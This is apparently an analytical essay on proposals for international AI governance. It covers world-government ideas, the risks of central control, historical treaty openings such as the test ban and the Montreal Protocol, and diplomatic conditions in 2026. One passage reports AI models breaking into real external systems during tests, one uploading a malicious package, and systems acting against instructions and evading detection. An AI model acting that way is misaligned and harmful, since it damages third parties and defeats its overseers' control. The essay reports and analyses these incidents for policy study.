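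The idea that a weapon could make world government necessary goes back to the first months after Hiroshima. In November 1945, Albert Einstein argued in *The Atlantic Monthly* that the United States should give the secret of the bomb to a world government founded with Britain and the Soviet Union. It would control all military matters and intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority. He admitted he feared its tyranny, but feared another war more. Bertrand Russell wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 1946 that only an international government with a monopoly of serious armed force could permanently prevent great wars.

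Both men assumed that rival states would eventually fight, and that treaties would not restrain a state that thought its survival was at stake. In *AI will create a World Government*, Straus (2025) explains why federalists thought a league of states was not enough. A government can arrest one person who breaks the law, but a league can only coerce a whole country, which may mean war. Straus traces this argument from Hobbes through Alexander Hamilton to Russell. It won a mass following after 1945, then faded from discussion in the 1960s.

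The realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and interest, agreed about the danger but thought the remedy was impossible. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949) that a constitution cannot create a community. Police and courts keep order only where most people already share some loyalty, and Americans and Russians shared very little. Hans Morgenthau, in *Politics Among Nations* (1948), accepted that lasting peace would require a world state, but saw no people ready to transfer their loyalty to one. He expected a world state created by conquest to be totalitarian and fragile.

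Eighty years without a nuclear war count against Einstein and Russell's claim that world government was necessary, though Guerreschi points to near misses, and luck may explain part of the record. The case for world government might be stronger with AI. Nuclear peace has depended on a few governments that could threaten one another, and threats would not deter a system that had escaped everyone's control. Niebuhr's objection still applies, since a shared danger has not made Americans and Chinese into one community. But it is weaker against a body with limited powers, because two governments that distrust each other can agree to count AI chips even if they are much less likely to accept a common police force.

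### Despotism, error and the way out

The worst danger of a world authority is that its enemies would have nowhere to flee, as Edward Gibbon observed of Rome in 1776. In the Europe of his day, a ruler's enemy could escape to another country, but under a Roman emperor the known world was "a safe and dreary prison for his enemies." A world authority with the only advanced AI could be harder to escape than Rome, because no outside power could match it. Many dictatorships have ended because soldiers and officials refused to obey, and such an authority might need fewer of them.

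Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because a private company will probably build the first superintelligence, and one to ten people might then control it. This is a good argument if superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power. If several developers reach similar abilities at about the same time, power would be less concentrated even without a treaty, and the central authority could be the larger threat to freedom.

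A faction could also capture the authority without a coup. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* compares how existing bodies handle this risk. Unanimity protects weak members and produces high compliance, but it slows decisions. Weighted voting brings in powerful states, but it lowers compliance and raises the risk that those states exploit the others. Guerreschi's assembly and the joint project both rely on weighted votes. The two-power halt fully protects two countries but gives the rest very little protection.

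Central control can also reduce the risk of a fatal mistake while making other mistakes harder to correct. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging a dangerous model as safe, and one such mistake is enough to ruin everyone. The chance of ruin is then 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single laboratory with the same skill. But most mistakes in AI are not fatal, and competition helps correct those because rivals notice one another's errors and try other methods, while a monopoly can repeat a bad decision for years. The value of competition therefore depends largely on how likely the first serious mistake is to be fatal.

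Guerreschi's main answer to these fears is federalism. The new body would take only powers that can't safely be left to states, communities or citizens, and regular constitutional conventions would review those powers. Yet the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative also hopes that the body will become a "singleton", Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. In a national federation, the courts and the states can resist the center, and a charter for AI would need equally strong checks.

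Forethought's proposal comes closest to supplying this because it divides physical control. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country could trigger kill switches, and each founder would hold only part of the encrypted weights. A government that feared a takeover could then act without winning a vote. The author doubts that Washington would accept the kill switches and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy its share.

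A right to leave would be the simplest protection, but it conflicts with the authority's purpose. North Korea left the NPT and later tested a nuclear bomb. To prevent the same thing from happening with AI, Scher and colleagues would require a departing country to give a year's notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It could still be attacked afterward if it worked toward superintelligence, so leaving the institution would not free it from the institution's rules. Forethought would instead make its treaty temporary and require a permanent settlement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. That deadline would force a review, but whoever controlled the project would have the most bargaining power by then.

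### Whether a narrow authority could stay narrow

Giving a global authority a narrow mandate is the most persuasive answer to the fear of despotism. An authority that inspected only large data centers would have no reason to read anyone's messages or search anyone's home. Its mandate could stay this narrow as long as dangerous AI needed large data centers.

The exemption for small clusters shows how long that might last. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s can complete about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. Suppose that a model which takes 10^25 operations today is too dangerous to allow. The requirement must then fall fiftyfold before an exempt cluster could secretly train its equal in a year. Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the requirement threefold annually, so this would take

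ln 50 / ln 3 ≈ 3.6 years.

At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would take 2.2 years. The authority would then have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous too, but they doubt anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

They would restrict research to prevent this. If restrictions slowed the fall to 1.3-fold a year, an illustrative figure, the fiftyfold drop would take about 15 years. The authority would then have fewer computers to monitor but more people. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview people in this group and track where they work, which would be intrusive but limited. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences,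 and millions know the basics. Any of them could come up with a new method that needed only a few researchers and common hardware.

A narrow authority could delay the most expensive AI systems for some years without monitoring the general public. Once small computing clusters could evade a limit, the authority would have to expand its powers or let the limit lapse. Its founders would have to make that choice in advance, because officials who face it later will be under pressure to expand the authority's powers.

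### Treaties first or laws first

States have shown little interest in creating even the weaker bodies. Chesterman wrote in early 2025 that there was "no appetite" for anything as elaborate as an IAEA for AI, although he had argued for such an agency in 2021 and later served as principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI. His main evidence is the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024. The secretary-general had spoken warmly of an AI agency the year before, but the compact does not mention one. In it, members only asked him to propose an office to coordinate work within the UN.

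Chesterman also thinks the UN is badly suited to the job because it deals with states, while companies control AI. In its first resolution on AI, in March 2024, the General Assembly could only encourage the private sector to obey the law. More than a hundred states belong to none of the prominent international efforts on AI governance, and many people in developing countries worry more about missing out on AI than about its misuse.

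The Trump administration then attacked other countries and organizations for trying to coordinate AI rules, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. The administration left some room for work on cybersecurity and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) because it recognized that failures there could be catastrophic. A body that dealt only with catastrophes would suit that position better than a general regulator.

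LaRoche and Panda want governments to govern AI at home before they aim for international frameworks. They argue that the domestic work was also the harder part with nuclear weapons. Most of the designs in the table depend on domestic regulation, which supports part of their case. Belfield's agency would have nothing to inspect without national regulators, and Scher and colleagues' proposal would need each government to pass laws against forbidden training and research. Domestic rules would also do some good even if no treaty followed.

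In *Want AI Regulation?*, Laiq wants the opposite order, starting with a deal between the United States and China. Her view gets some support from Chesterman, who finds that most governments outside the European Union hesitate to regulate AI for fear of losing their competitive edge. If each waits for the others, insisting on domestic law first could mean that nobody acts. There is also precedent for passing domestic law after a treaty. In 1998, after the Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed the act that bound American companies to it.

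The right order probably depends on how far a rule would set a country back in a race. A government can require its companies to report large training runs, protect their model weights and admit auditors without falling far behind anyone, so it has little reason to wait for a treaty. But a country that capped training alone would let its rivals take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

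## How long past openings for collective action lasted

In July 1963, after almost five years of formal talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took eleven days to agree on a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Governments that have waited years for one another to act can sometimes agree quickly, and there are several theories about when this happens.

### Why openings appear and close

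The political scientist John Kingdon described policy windows in a 1984 study of the American federal government. Officials notice problems, specialists work out solutions, and political moods and majorities shift. Kingdon found that these three processes run largely independently, and that a major change needs all of them to line up at once. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that attention can jump to another problem quickly, while a solution that specialists and politicians will accept takes much longer to develop, so someone usually needs to have one ready before the crisis. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Officials may stop paying attention to a problem unless they know a solution exists.

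Commons Library, a site for campaigners, lists several reasons windows close: people come to think the problem is fixed, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single proposal wins out. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that a window can close before there is enough evidence for a workable solution.

Kingdon studied one government, but a treaty needs a window in several capitals at once. If two governments are each receptive to a deal one year in five, independently of each other, both are receptive only one year in 25. An event that frightens both can make their windows coincide, and this may be a shock's main contribution. But *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and 'pragmatic engagement'* examines the Obama administration's 2009 change of policy toward military-run Myanmar and argues that foreign policy windows vary in size and may be harder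 to exploit than the success stories suggest.

Scholars of institutions use a related idea, the critical juncture, which Capoccia and Kelemen (2007) define in *The Study of Critical Junctures* as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. The period only has to be short relative to what follows, so a decade could count if the resulting institution lasts a century. The longer the period goes on, though, the more likely the usual constraints are to return. A juncture can also end with the old arrangements back in place. A juncture for one institution may not be one for another. In 1945, governments were ready to found a general security organization, but this does not prove they were ready to give up control of atomic energy.

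In *After Victory* (2000), Ikenberry argues that the largest openings come after major wars. He lists 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945, which are 26 to 104 years apart. War destroys the old rules and leaves the winner with a "windfall" of power. The winner can dominate, withdraw, or build an order that others will accept, which means reassuring them by limiting its own freedom. Ikenberry expects this to work best when the winner is much more powerful than the other states and the states involved are democracies. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised the account of restraint but was skeptical of Ikenberry's central idea that institutions bind great powers. In 1946 the United States was much more powerful than other states, but the Soviet Union, the country it most needed to bind, was a dictatorship that expected to catch up.

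David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) argues that a technology is easiest to change early, when nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and armies depend on it. Kingdon's window usually requires a visible problem, so it tends to open after the period Collingridge thought easiest. Control is most likely to succeed when people can still replace the technology cheaply after they discover the harm.

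### Eight attempts compared

The times below run from the event that people usually treat as the trigger, or from the nearest equivalent where there was no shock.

| Attempt | Shock or trigger | Time to signature | Who led | What was left out | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations, 1919 | First World War; armistice in November 1918 | 7.5 months | United States, Britain | Its own armed force; the United States never joined | No, it failed in the 1930s |
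| International control of aviation, 1920s to 1945 | Bombing in both world wars | Never signed | France, then British and American campaigners | Everything except technical and safety rules, agreed in 1944 | The modest version did |
| United Nations, 1945 | Second World War; German surrender in May 1945 | 7 weeks | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Atomic energy; standing forces | Yes, though vetoes often block it |
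| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | None; a joint research program from July 1957 | 29 months | United States | Mining; a settlement of territorial claims | Yes |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | 9 months | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Underground tests; France and China | Yes, for the three leaders |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | China's first nuclear test, October 1964 | 44 months | United States, Soviet Union | A deadline for disarmament; several future nuclear states | Mostly |
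| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None; American renunciation in November 1969 | 28 months | Britain, United States, Soviet Union | Verification | The Soviet Union secretly violated it |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ozone-hole paper, May 1985 | 28 months | United States, Canada, Nordic countries, UN officials | A full phase-out; many other chemicals | Yes, and governments tightened it |

The Antarctic Treaty shows that states can agree without a disaster to prompt them. In 1948 the United States proposed a form of shared rule to the countries with territorial claims, but most of them refused. A decade later, scientists from twelve countries worked on the continent together during the International Geophysical Year. The same twelve countries then signed a treaty that froze the claims without settling them, banned military activity and let each of them inspect any station at any time.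 Inspections usually frighten governments, but these countries had little to hide in Antarctica and so had little reason to object.

No single shock led to the Biological Weapons Convention either. Britain proposed in 1968 to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. President Nixon renounced biological weapons the following year, partly because the United States saw little need for them when it had nuclear weapons. The negotiators reached agreement by leaving out inspections. The Soviet Union signed, then expanded a hidden program that employed tens of thousands of people. President Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992. Governments tried to add compliance checks, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

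Zaidi and Dafoe think the attempt to control aviation may be the next best analogy for the control of atomic energy. At the Geneva disarmament conference in 1932, France proposed putting civil aviation under international control and giving the League an air force. Germany walked out the next year and the conference failed. The Second World War revived the idea. Chesterman recounts that American international lawyers discussed an international air force in detail at their 1944 meeting, but enthusiasm had faded a few months later when the great powers met at Dumbarton Oaks to draft plans for the United Nations. The Soviet delegation raised the possibility of such a force there, and the compromise let countries lend national units instead. That December, a conference in Chicago rejected an Australian and New Zealand plan for international ownership of the main air routes and adopted common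 rules for national airlines.

### The United Nations as a second chance

Before anyone applied the phrase "second chance" to AI, Divine's *Second Chance* (1967) used it for the founding of the United Nations. The book follows a small group of Americans who kept campaigning for a world organization after the Senate rejected the League, with what Kirkus Reviews calls "pitifully small funds". They fit Kingdon's description of advocates who keep a solution ready and wait for the problem to return.

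The first chance lasted about a year. Republicans won control of the Senate six days before the armistice of November 11, 1918. President Wilson took no senator to the Paris peace conference, and he made the League's founding document part of the peace treaty, so anyone who disliked the treaty had a reason to oppose the League. The Senate first rejected the treaty on November 19, 1919. In March 1920 it fell seven votes short of the two-thirds needed, after Wilson urged his own party to reject that version because of the conditions attached.

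Franklin Roosevelt's administration had studied this failure. It began planning before the United States entered the war, and in 1943 both houses of Congress voted in principle to join an international organization. Roosevelt kept the United Nations Charter separate from any peace treaty and sent leading senators from both parties to the San Francisco conference. The delegates signed the Charter on June 26, 1945, while the war with Japan continued. A month later the Senate approved it by 89 votes to 2.

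The great powers joined the United Nations partly because each could veto action against itself. When smaller countries objected, Senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of delegates to show them that rejecting the veto would mean having no Charter. Without the veto, which Guerreschi objects to, the Soviet Union would probably have refused to join, and the US Senate might have rejected the Charter too.

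Historians disagree about how generous the United States was in shaping the postwar order. The historian Stephen Wertheim argues, according to New Rambler Review's *When the US Chose Power*, that this order was only "superficially multilateralist" and served to legitimize American military supremacy. Ikenberry gives the United States more credit for restraining itself. On either account, the United States, as the strongest state, had much to gain from the new organization, which made it easier to accept than a plan that required giving up the bomb.

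The US Senate approved the UN Charter nine days before the bombing of Hiroshima. John Foster Dulles, who had advised the American delegation, later called it "a pre-atomic age charter". Almost no one at the San Francisco conference knew about the bomb, so they designed the organization with only conventional weapons in mind. States then had to negotiate atomic control separately, after they had lost much of their wartime unity.

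This second chance came 26 years after the first, and only because of a second world war, so it gives little reason to expect another one for AI.

### The test ban

People had wanted an end to nuclear tests since March 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test hit a Japanese fishing boat. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a halt a month later. Formal talks began in October 1958, and the nuclear powers suspended testing while they talked. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

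Inspections were the main obstacle to a test ban, but only underground tests required them. In April 1959 President Eisenhower offered to begin with a ban on tests in the atmosphere, and Khrushchev refused. On August 27, 1962, the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties, one banning all tests and the other exempting underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected both. A text very close to the eventual treaty therefore existed seven weeks before the missile crisis began.

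The crisis took months to produce an agreement. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wrote that they wanted progress on disarmament, but they spent the winter stuck on the number of inspections. The first, modest result was a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, agreed in June 1963. That month Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. On July 2 Khrushchev accepted the partial ban he had refused the summer before. The negotiators no longer needed inspections, and they finished on July 25.

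The missile crisis was one of several developments that led to the 1963 test ban treaty. Parents were alarmed about radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth. The nuclear powers had carried out 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year, so their weapons designers had plenty of new data. Khrushchev was also breaking with China, which objected to the treaty. We cannot know whether the other developments would have been enough without the crisis.

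The opening was short. Kennedy died within four months of the signing of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964. By then the treaty had also weakened the case for going further. It eliminated most of the fallout, which was what worried the public, but testing continued underground. Kennedy had promised American military leaders a vigorous underground program to win their support. Well over half of all nuclear tests have taken place since the treaty. A comprehensive ban did not open for signature until 1996 and has never entered into force.

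### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable gases that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Other governments did less, and international talks moved slowly through the early 1980s.

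In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which promised research and cooperation but required no cuts. They also agreed to work toward a binding protocol. Eight weeks later, three British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. Negotiators had therefore agreed on a process and had competing proposals for cuts before they knew about the ozone hole.

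It is uncertain how much the discovery of the ozone hole helped the Montreal Protocol negotiations. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later wrote that the hole did not figure in the talks because scientists could not yet explain it. But it got a great deal of public attention, which may have affected the instructions delegates received from home. Its effect is clearer after the signing. In March 1988 a large scientific review tied ozone loss to human-made chemicals, and within weeks the American company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, promised to stop making CFCs.

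Several features made CFCs unusually easy to control:

- *Substitutes.* DuPont had looked for alternatives in the 1970s and largely stopped when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them. A treaty would create that market.
- *Few producers.* A small number of chemical companies, mostly in rich countries, made nearly all the CFCs. DuPont made about a quarter, but they brought in only around 2 percent of its revenue.
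- *Trade measures.* Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. As more countries joined, staying out became less attractive. The economist Scott Barrett considers these measures essential to the treaty's success.
- *Money and time for poorer countries.* Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 richer countries also created a fund to pay for the change, starting with $160 million over three years and rising to $240 million if China and India joined. Both did.

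The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 only required members to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of three related chemicals. But a large majority of members could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change would bind everyone without new ratification. They did so in 1990 and 1992, bringing the end of CFC production in rich countries forward to 1996. By contrast, any amendment to the 1963 test ban needed the consent of all three original powers, so when other members called a conference in 1991 to extend the ban to underground tests, American opposition was enough to stop them.

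American officials also had little reason to fear being cheated. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion over the long run and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had cut CFCs on its own, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, some 65 times the cost. These figures depend heavily on how lives saved far in the future are valued, but the conclusion would hold even if they were wrong by a factor of ten. A country in this position can act without waiting for its rivals, whereas a country that holds back alone in an arms race may lose.

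On climate change, governments copied the formula they had used for the ozone layer. They signed a framework convention in 1992 and added binding cuts in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. But the fuels they wanted to limit powered most of the world economy, had no cheap replacement at the time, and came from many producers. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 percent higher than in 1990. The availability of substitutes evidently did more for the ozone layer than good treaty design, though the design helped members act quickly once the substitutes arrived.

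Even this treaty had violations. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery. Outsiders could detect the violation because these gases can be measured in the open air with the right instruments, unlike the work inside a Soviet germ laboratory.

### Shocks, drafts and partial deals

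A shock is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agreement. Five of the seven signed agreements in the table followed a shock, but the Antarctic and biological weapons treaties did not. Hiroshima was a greater shock than any of the later ones, and the negotiations that followed it failed. Five out of seven is also weak evidence that shocks lead to agreements. If only half of all treaties followed a shock, a random sample of seven would still include five or more that did about 23 percent of the time.

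All seven agreements had a text or detailed proposal in circulation before the trigger or soon after it, but so did the failures. France had a plan for aviation in 1932, and the American plan for atomic energy in 1946 was among the most detailed of all. A draft lets governments move quickly once they want an agreement, but we can't predict from a draft whether they will want one.

Partial deals have a better record than comprehensive ones. States banned nuclear tests in the air when they could not agree to ban them underground, and they banned biological weapons two decades before chemical ones. ControlAI makes the same point about the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s, which fell far short of the 1946 plan but let each superpower monitor the other with less reliance on inspectors and prepared the way for larger cuts. Ferguson, who also wants a limited deal on AI, concedes that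 those agreements were fragile. Partial deals look more successful partly because every treaty leaves something out, so any treaty that succeeds can be counted as partial. The record also doesn't show that a partial deal leads to a full one. The ozone treaty expanded quickly, but the test ban may have eased the public alarm that a broader treaty needed.

The most serious problem is dating the windows. The table uses late starting points, and earlier ones are just as defensible:

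| Agreement | From a late start | From an early start |
|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | 7.5 months (armistice) | 59 months (outbreak of war) |
| United Nations | 1.6 months (German surrender) | 70 months (outbreak of war) |
| Partial Test Ban | 9 months (missile crisis) | 113 months (fallout accident of 1954) |
| NPT | 44 months (Chinese test) | 116 months (Ireland's first proposal, 1958) |
| Montreal Protocol | 28 months (ozone-hole paper) | 159 months (Molina and Rowland's warning) |

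The median is nine months on one choice and more than nine years on the other, so a campaigner can cite the first column to stress urgency or the second to encourage patience. Cairney and Zahariadis raise a related worry about Kingdon's theory as a whole, that its concepts are so flexible that researchers struggle to pin them down and measure their effects. If someone identifies a window only after a treaty has been agreed, the claim that treaties need windows cannot be disproved.

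Closing dates are a little firmer. The opening for the United States to join the League of Nations lasted about 12 months, from the armistice to the Senate's first vote. Serious hope for international control of atomic energy lasted about 10 months after Hiroshima. The test-ban opening lasted 13 months if it ended with Kennedy's death, or two years if it ended with Khrushchev's removal. About a year is a fair estimate for an opening that depends on a crisis and a few leaders, but it rests on three cases. Concern about ozone lasted much longer, perhaps because the ozone hole returned every spring.

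The choice of cases is also biased toward famous treaties, because openings that nobody used leave little trace. Capoccia and Kelemen warn that ignoring such near misses can lead to false conclusions. Covid-19 killed millions of people and disrupted every country at once, yet the World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. They left the disputed rules on sharing dangerous pathogens for a separate annex. Adding more cases like this would make shocks look less useful and lengthen the typical delay.

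The same bias affects second chances, because people mostly use the phrase for chances that came. A second chance came after 11 years for Antarctica and after 26 for world organization. Supporters of a complete test ban waited 33 years after 1963 for a treaty that is still not in force. Nobody has yet created the international air force that France proposed in 1932.

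## Whether the conditions for an opening exist for AI

Four conditions helped international control of atomic energy become American policy in 1946. People feared the new weapon, the war had discredited the old international order, the United States was willing to lead in building a new one, and scientists had organized to argue for international control. Each condition has some counterpart for AI in 2026.

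### Fear of AI

Americans were worried about AI before any of this year's incidents. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half were more concerned, up from 37 percent in 2021, and 10 percent were more excited. Because the question was about daily life, the answers include worries about jobs and fake videos as well as any fear of catastrophe. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 people that spring, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules.

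The public also expects less from AI than its developers do. In August 2026 surveys that Anthropic published as *The AI expectations gap*, 91 percent of responding Anthropic staff thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. Many people can therefore dislike AI without sharing the developers' sense of urgency.

None of these questions mentioned an authority with inspectors. In 1945, Americans favored a promise not to use atomic bombs much more than they favored the means of enforcing it. Support for slowing AI might similarly shrink once people heard what enforcement involved.

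The year's most alarming incidents came from safety testing. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment. According to CNN and The Indian Express, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

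On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate a slowdown, and his competitors Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). On September 23, Yoshua Bengio told a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Two days later, Washington and Beijing announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

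This looks like a fairly small political shock. Trump and Xi had already planned to meet in September, and AI had been on their agenda in May. The break-ins probably influenced what the two governments agreed to, since a channel for incidents is an obvious response to them. But they did not make Trump want restrictions. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said at that same meeting that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

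In a potentially more serious case, Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, the companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was valid and also saw no immediate threat.

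It is too early to know what governments will do about this, but there are reasons to doubt that it will lead them toward a treaty. Kingdon observed that officials pay more attention to a problem when they know of a solution. The solution here is for organizations to replace their encryption, which a country can do on its own. The weaknesses do not affect newer American standards, and both companies plan to switch to those by the middle of 2027.

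The discovery could even sharpen the rivalry between the United States and China, much as Hiroshima sharpened Stalin's rivalry with the United States. New encryption protects future messages, but not those a spy agency has already recorded. The companies told the US government first, so Beijing may suspect that American intelligence will use what it learned.

### A failing international order

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. Trump wants a replacement that includes China. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), so China has less reason to accept limits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but its 2015 and 2022 review conferences both ended without an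 agreed final document.

On November 19, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held an unprecedented three-way summit in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date and announced no arms control talks. They also pledged to reform the United Nations and to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts. Putin, who is under an International Criminal Court arrest warrant, acknowledged afterward that their declaration was not binding, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

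The expiry of old agreements could make a new one easier to reach. Governments created the United Nations after the League of Nations had plainly failed. These three leaders are also at least willing to try unusual meetings. Washington could negotiate on AI and nuclear weapons together, for example by offering China concessions on AI chips in return for nuclear talks.

But the complaint about the old order has changed. After the Second World War, most governments thought the League had been too weak and wanted something stronger. Trump, by contrast, went into the Shenzhen talks promising to protect national sovereignty from "rogue globalist organizations" such as the International Criminal Court. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told Reuters that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," and found this pushback against international courts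 and norms the most interesting part of the summit.

There has also been no recent general war among the great powers, the event that Ikenberry thinks produces the largest openings. As of 2026, Russia is still fighting in Ukraine.

These conditions are bad for a world authority in which an assembly can outvote the great powers. They are less bad for a deal between the United States and China, since the leaders in Shenzhen objected much more to rules set by others than to bargaining with one another. Such a deal could still fail for other reasons, and smaller countries would have little say in it.

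### A power able and willing to lead

In 2026, governments discussed AI more often than they agreed to do anything about it.

| Date | Meeting | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 13 to 15 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Discussion of AI |
| September 23 | UN Security Council meeting, New York | Briefings from Bengio, Altman and Amodei |
| September 25 | Trump and Xi, Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
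| November 9 | Paris Call, six countries and ten companies | A promise of a common framework for evaluating frontier models |
| November 19 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Agreement that humans should stay involved in military decisions |
| November 21 | UN arms conference, Geneva | Two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons, with their legal force undecided |
| November 23 | AI safety summit, Bridgetown, Barbados | A call for a global framework within a year |

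The September agreement between the United States and China is the most promising sign of an opening. It provides for a dialogue in which the two governments will exchange views on AI's risks and benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

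The public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). At the Security Council, Bengio had called for a common definition of an AI incident, which the channel will need to be useful. A company that discovers a break-in may also want to keep it secret, and its government may agree.

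The closest precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow in 1963, which came weeks before the test ban. But the superpowers already had a draft treaty to return to, and the American and Chinese governments have no comparable draft on AI.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent called the agreement on military AI one of the major achievements of Trump's trip. It goes further than a November 2024 commitment, in which President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first said that humans should be involved in any military decision the AI makes, but then said only that no major operation should begin without human involvement. The second version would let a drone choose its own targets once a person had started the operation,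 and either version would be hard to check from outside.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. Bessent argued that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought guardrails for AI were good, but he told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's two statements are compatible if by guardrails he means a few understandings with Xi and not an institution.

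According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain "always" under human control. This is warmer than anything Trump offered, though a country that is behind in AI gives up less by calling for restraint. Accepting foreign monitors in Chinese data centers would test Xi's commitment, but nothing either leader announced in Shenzhen required that.

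Domestic politics could also obstruct a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Trump's Republicans lost control of Congress in November. Democrats might like the idea of AI safety rules but distrust any that Trump negotiated. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, called the three-way summit "a historic embarrassment". Woodrow Wilson was in a similar position when he went to Paris in 1918, just after his party lost the Senate.

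UN Secretary-General António Guterres is much more ambitious. In Bridgetown he asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He cannot compel them to act, and his term ends on December 31, 2026, almost eleven months before his deadline.

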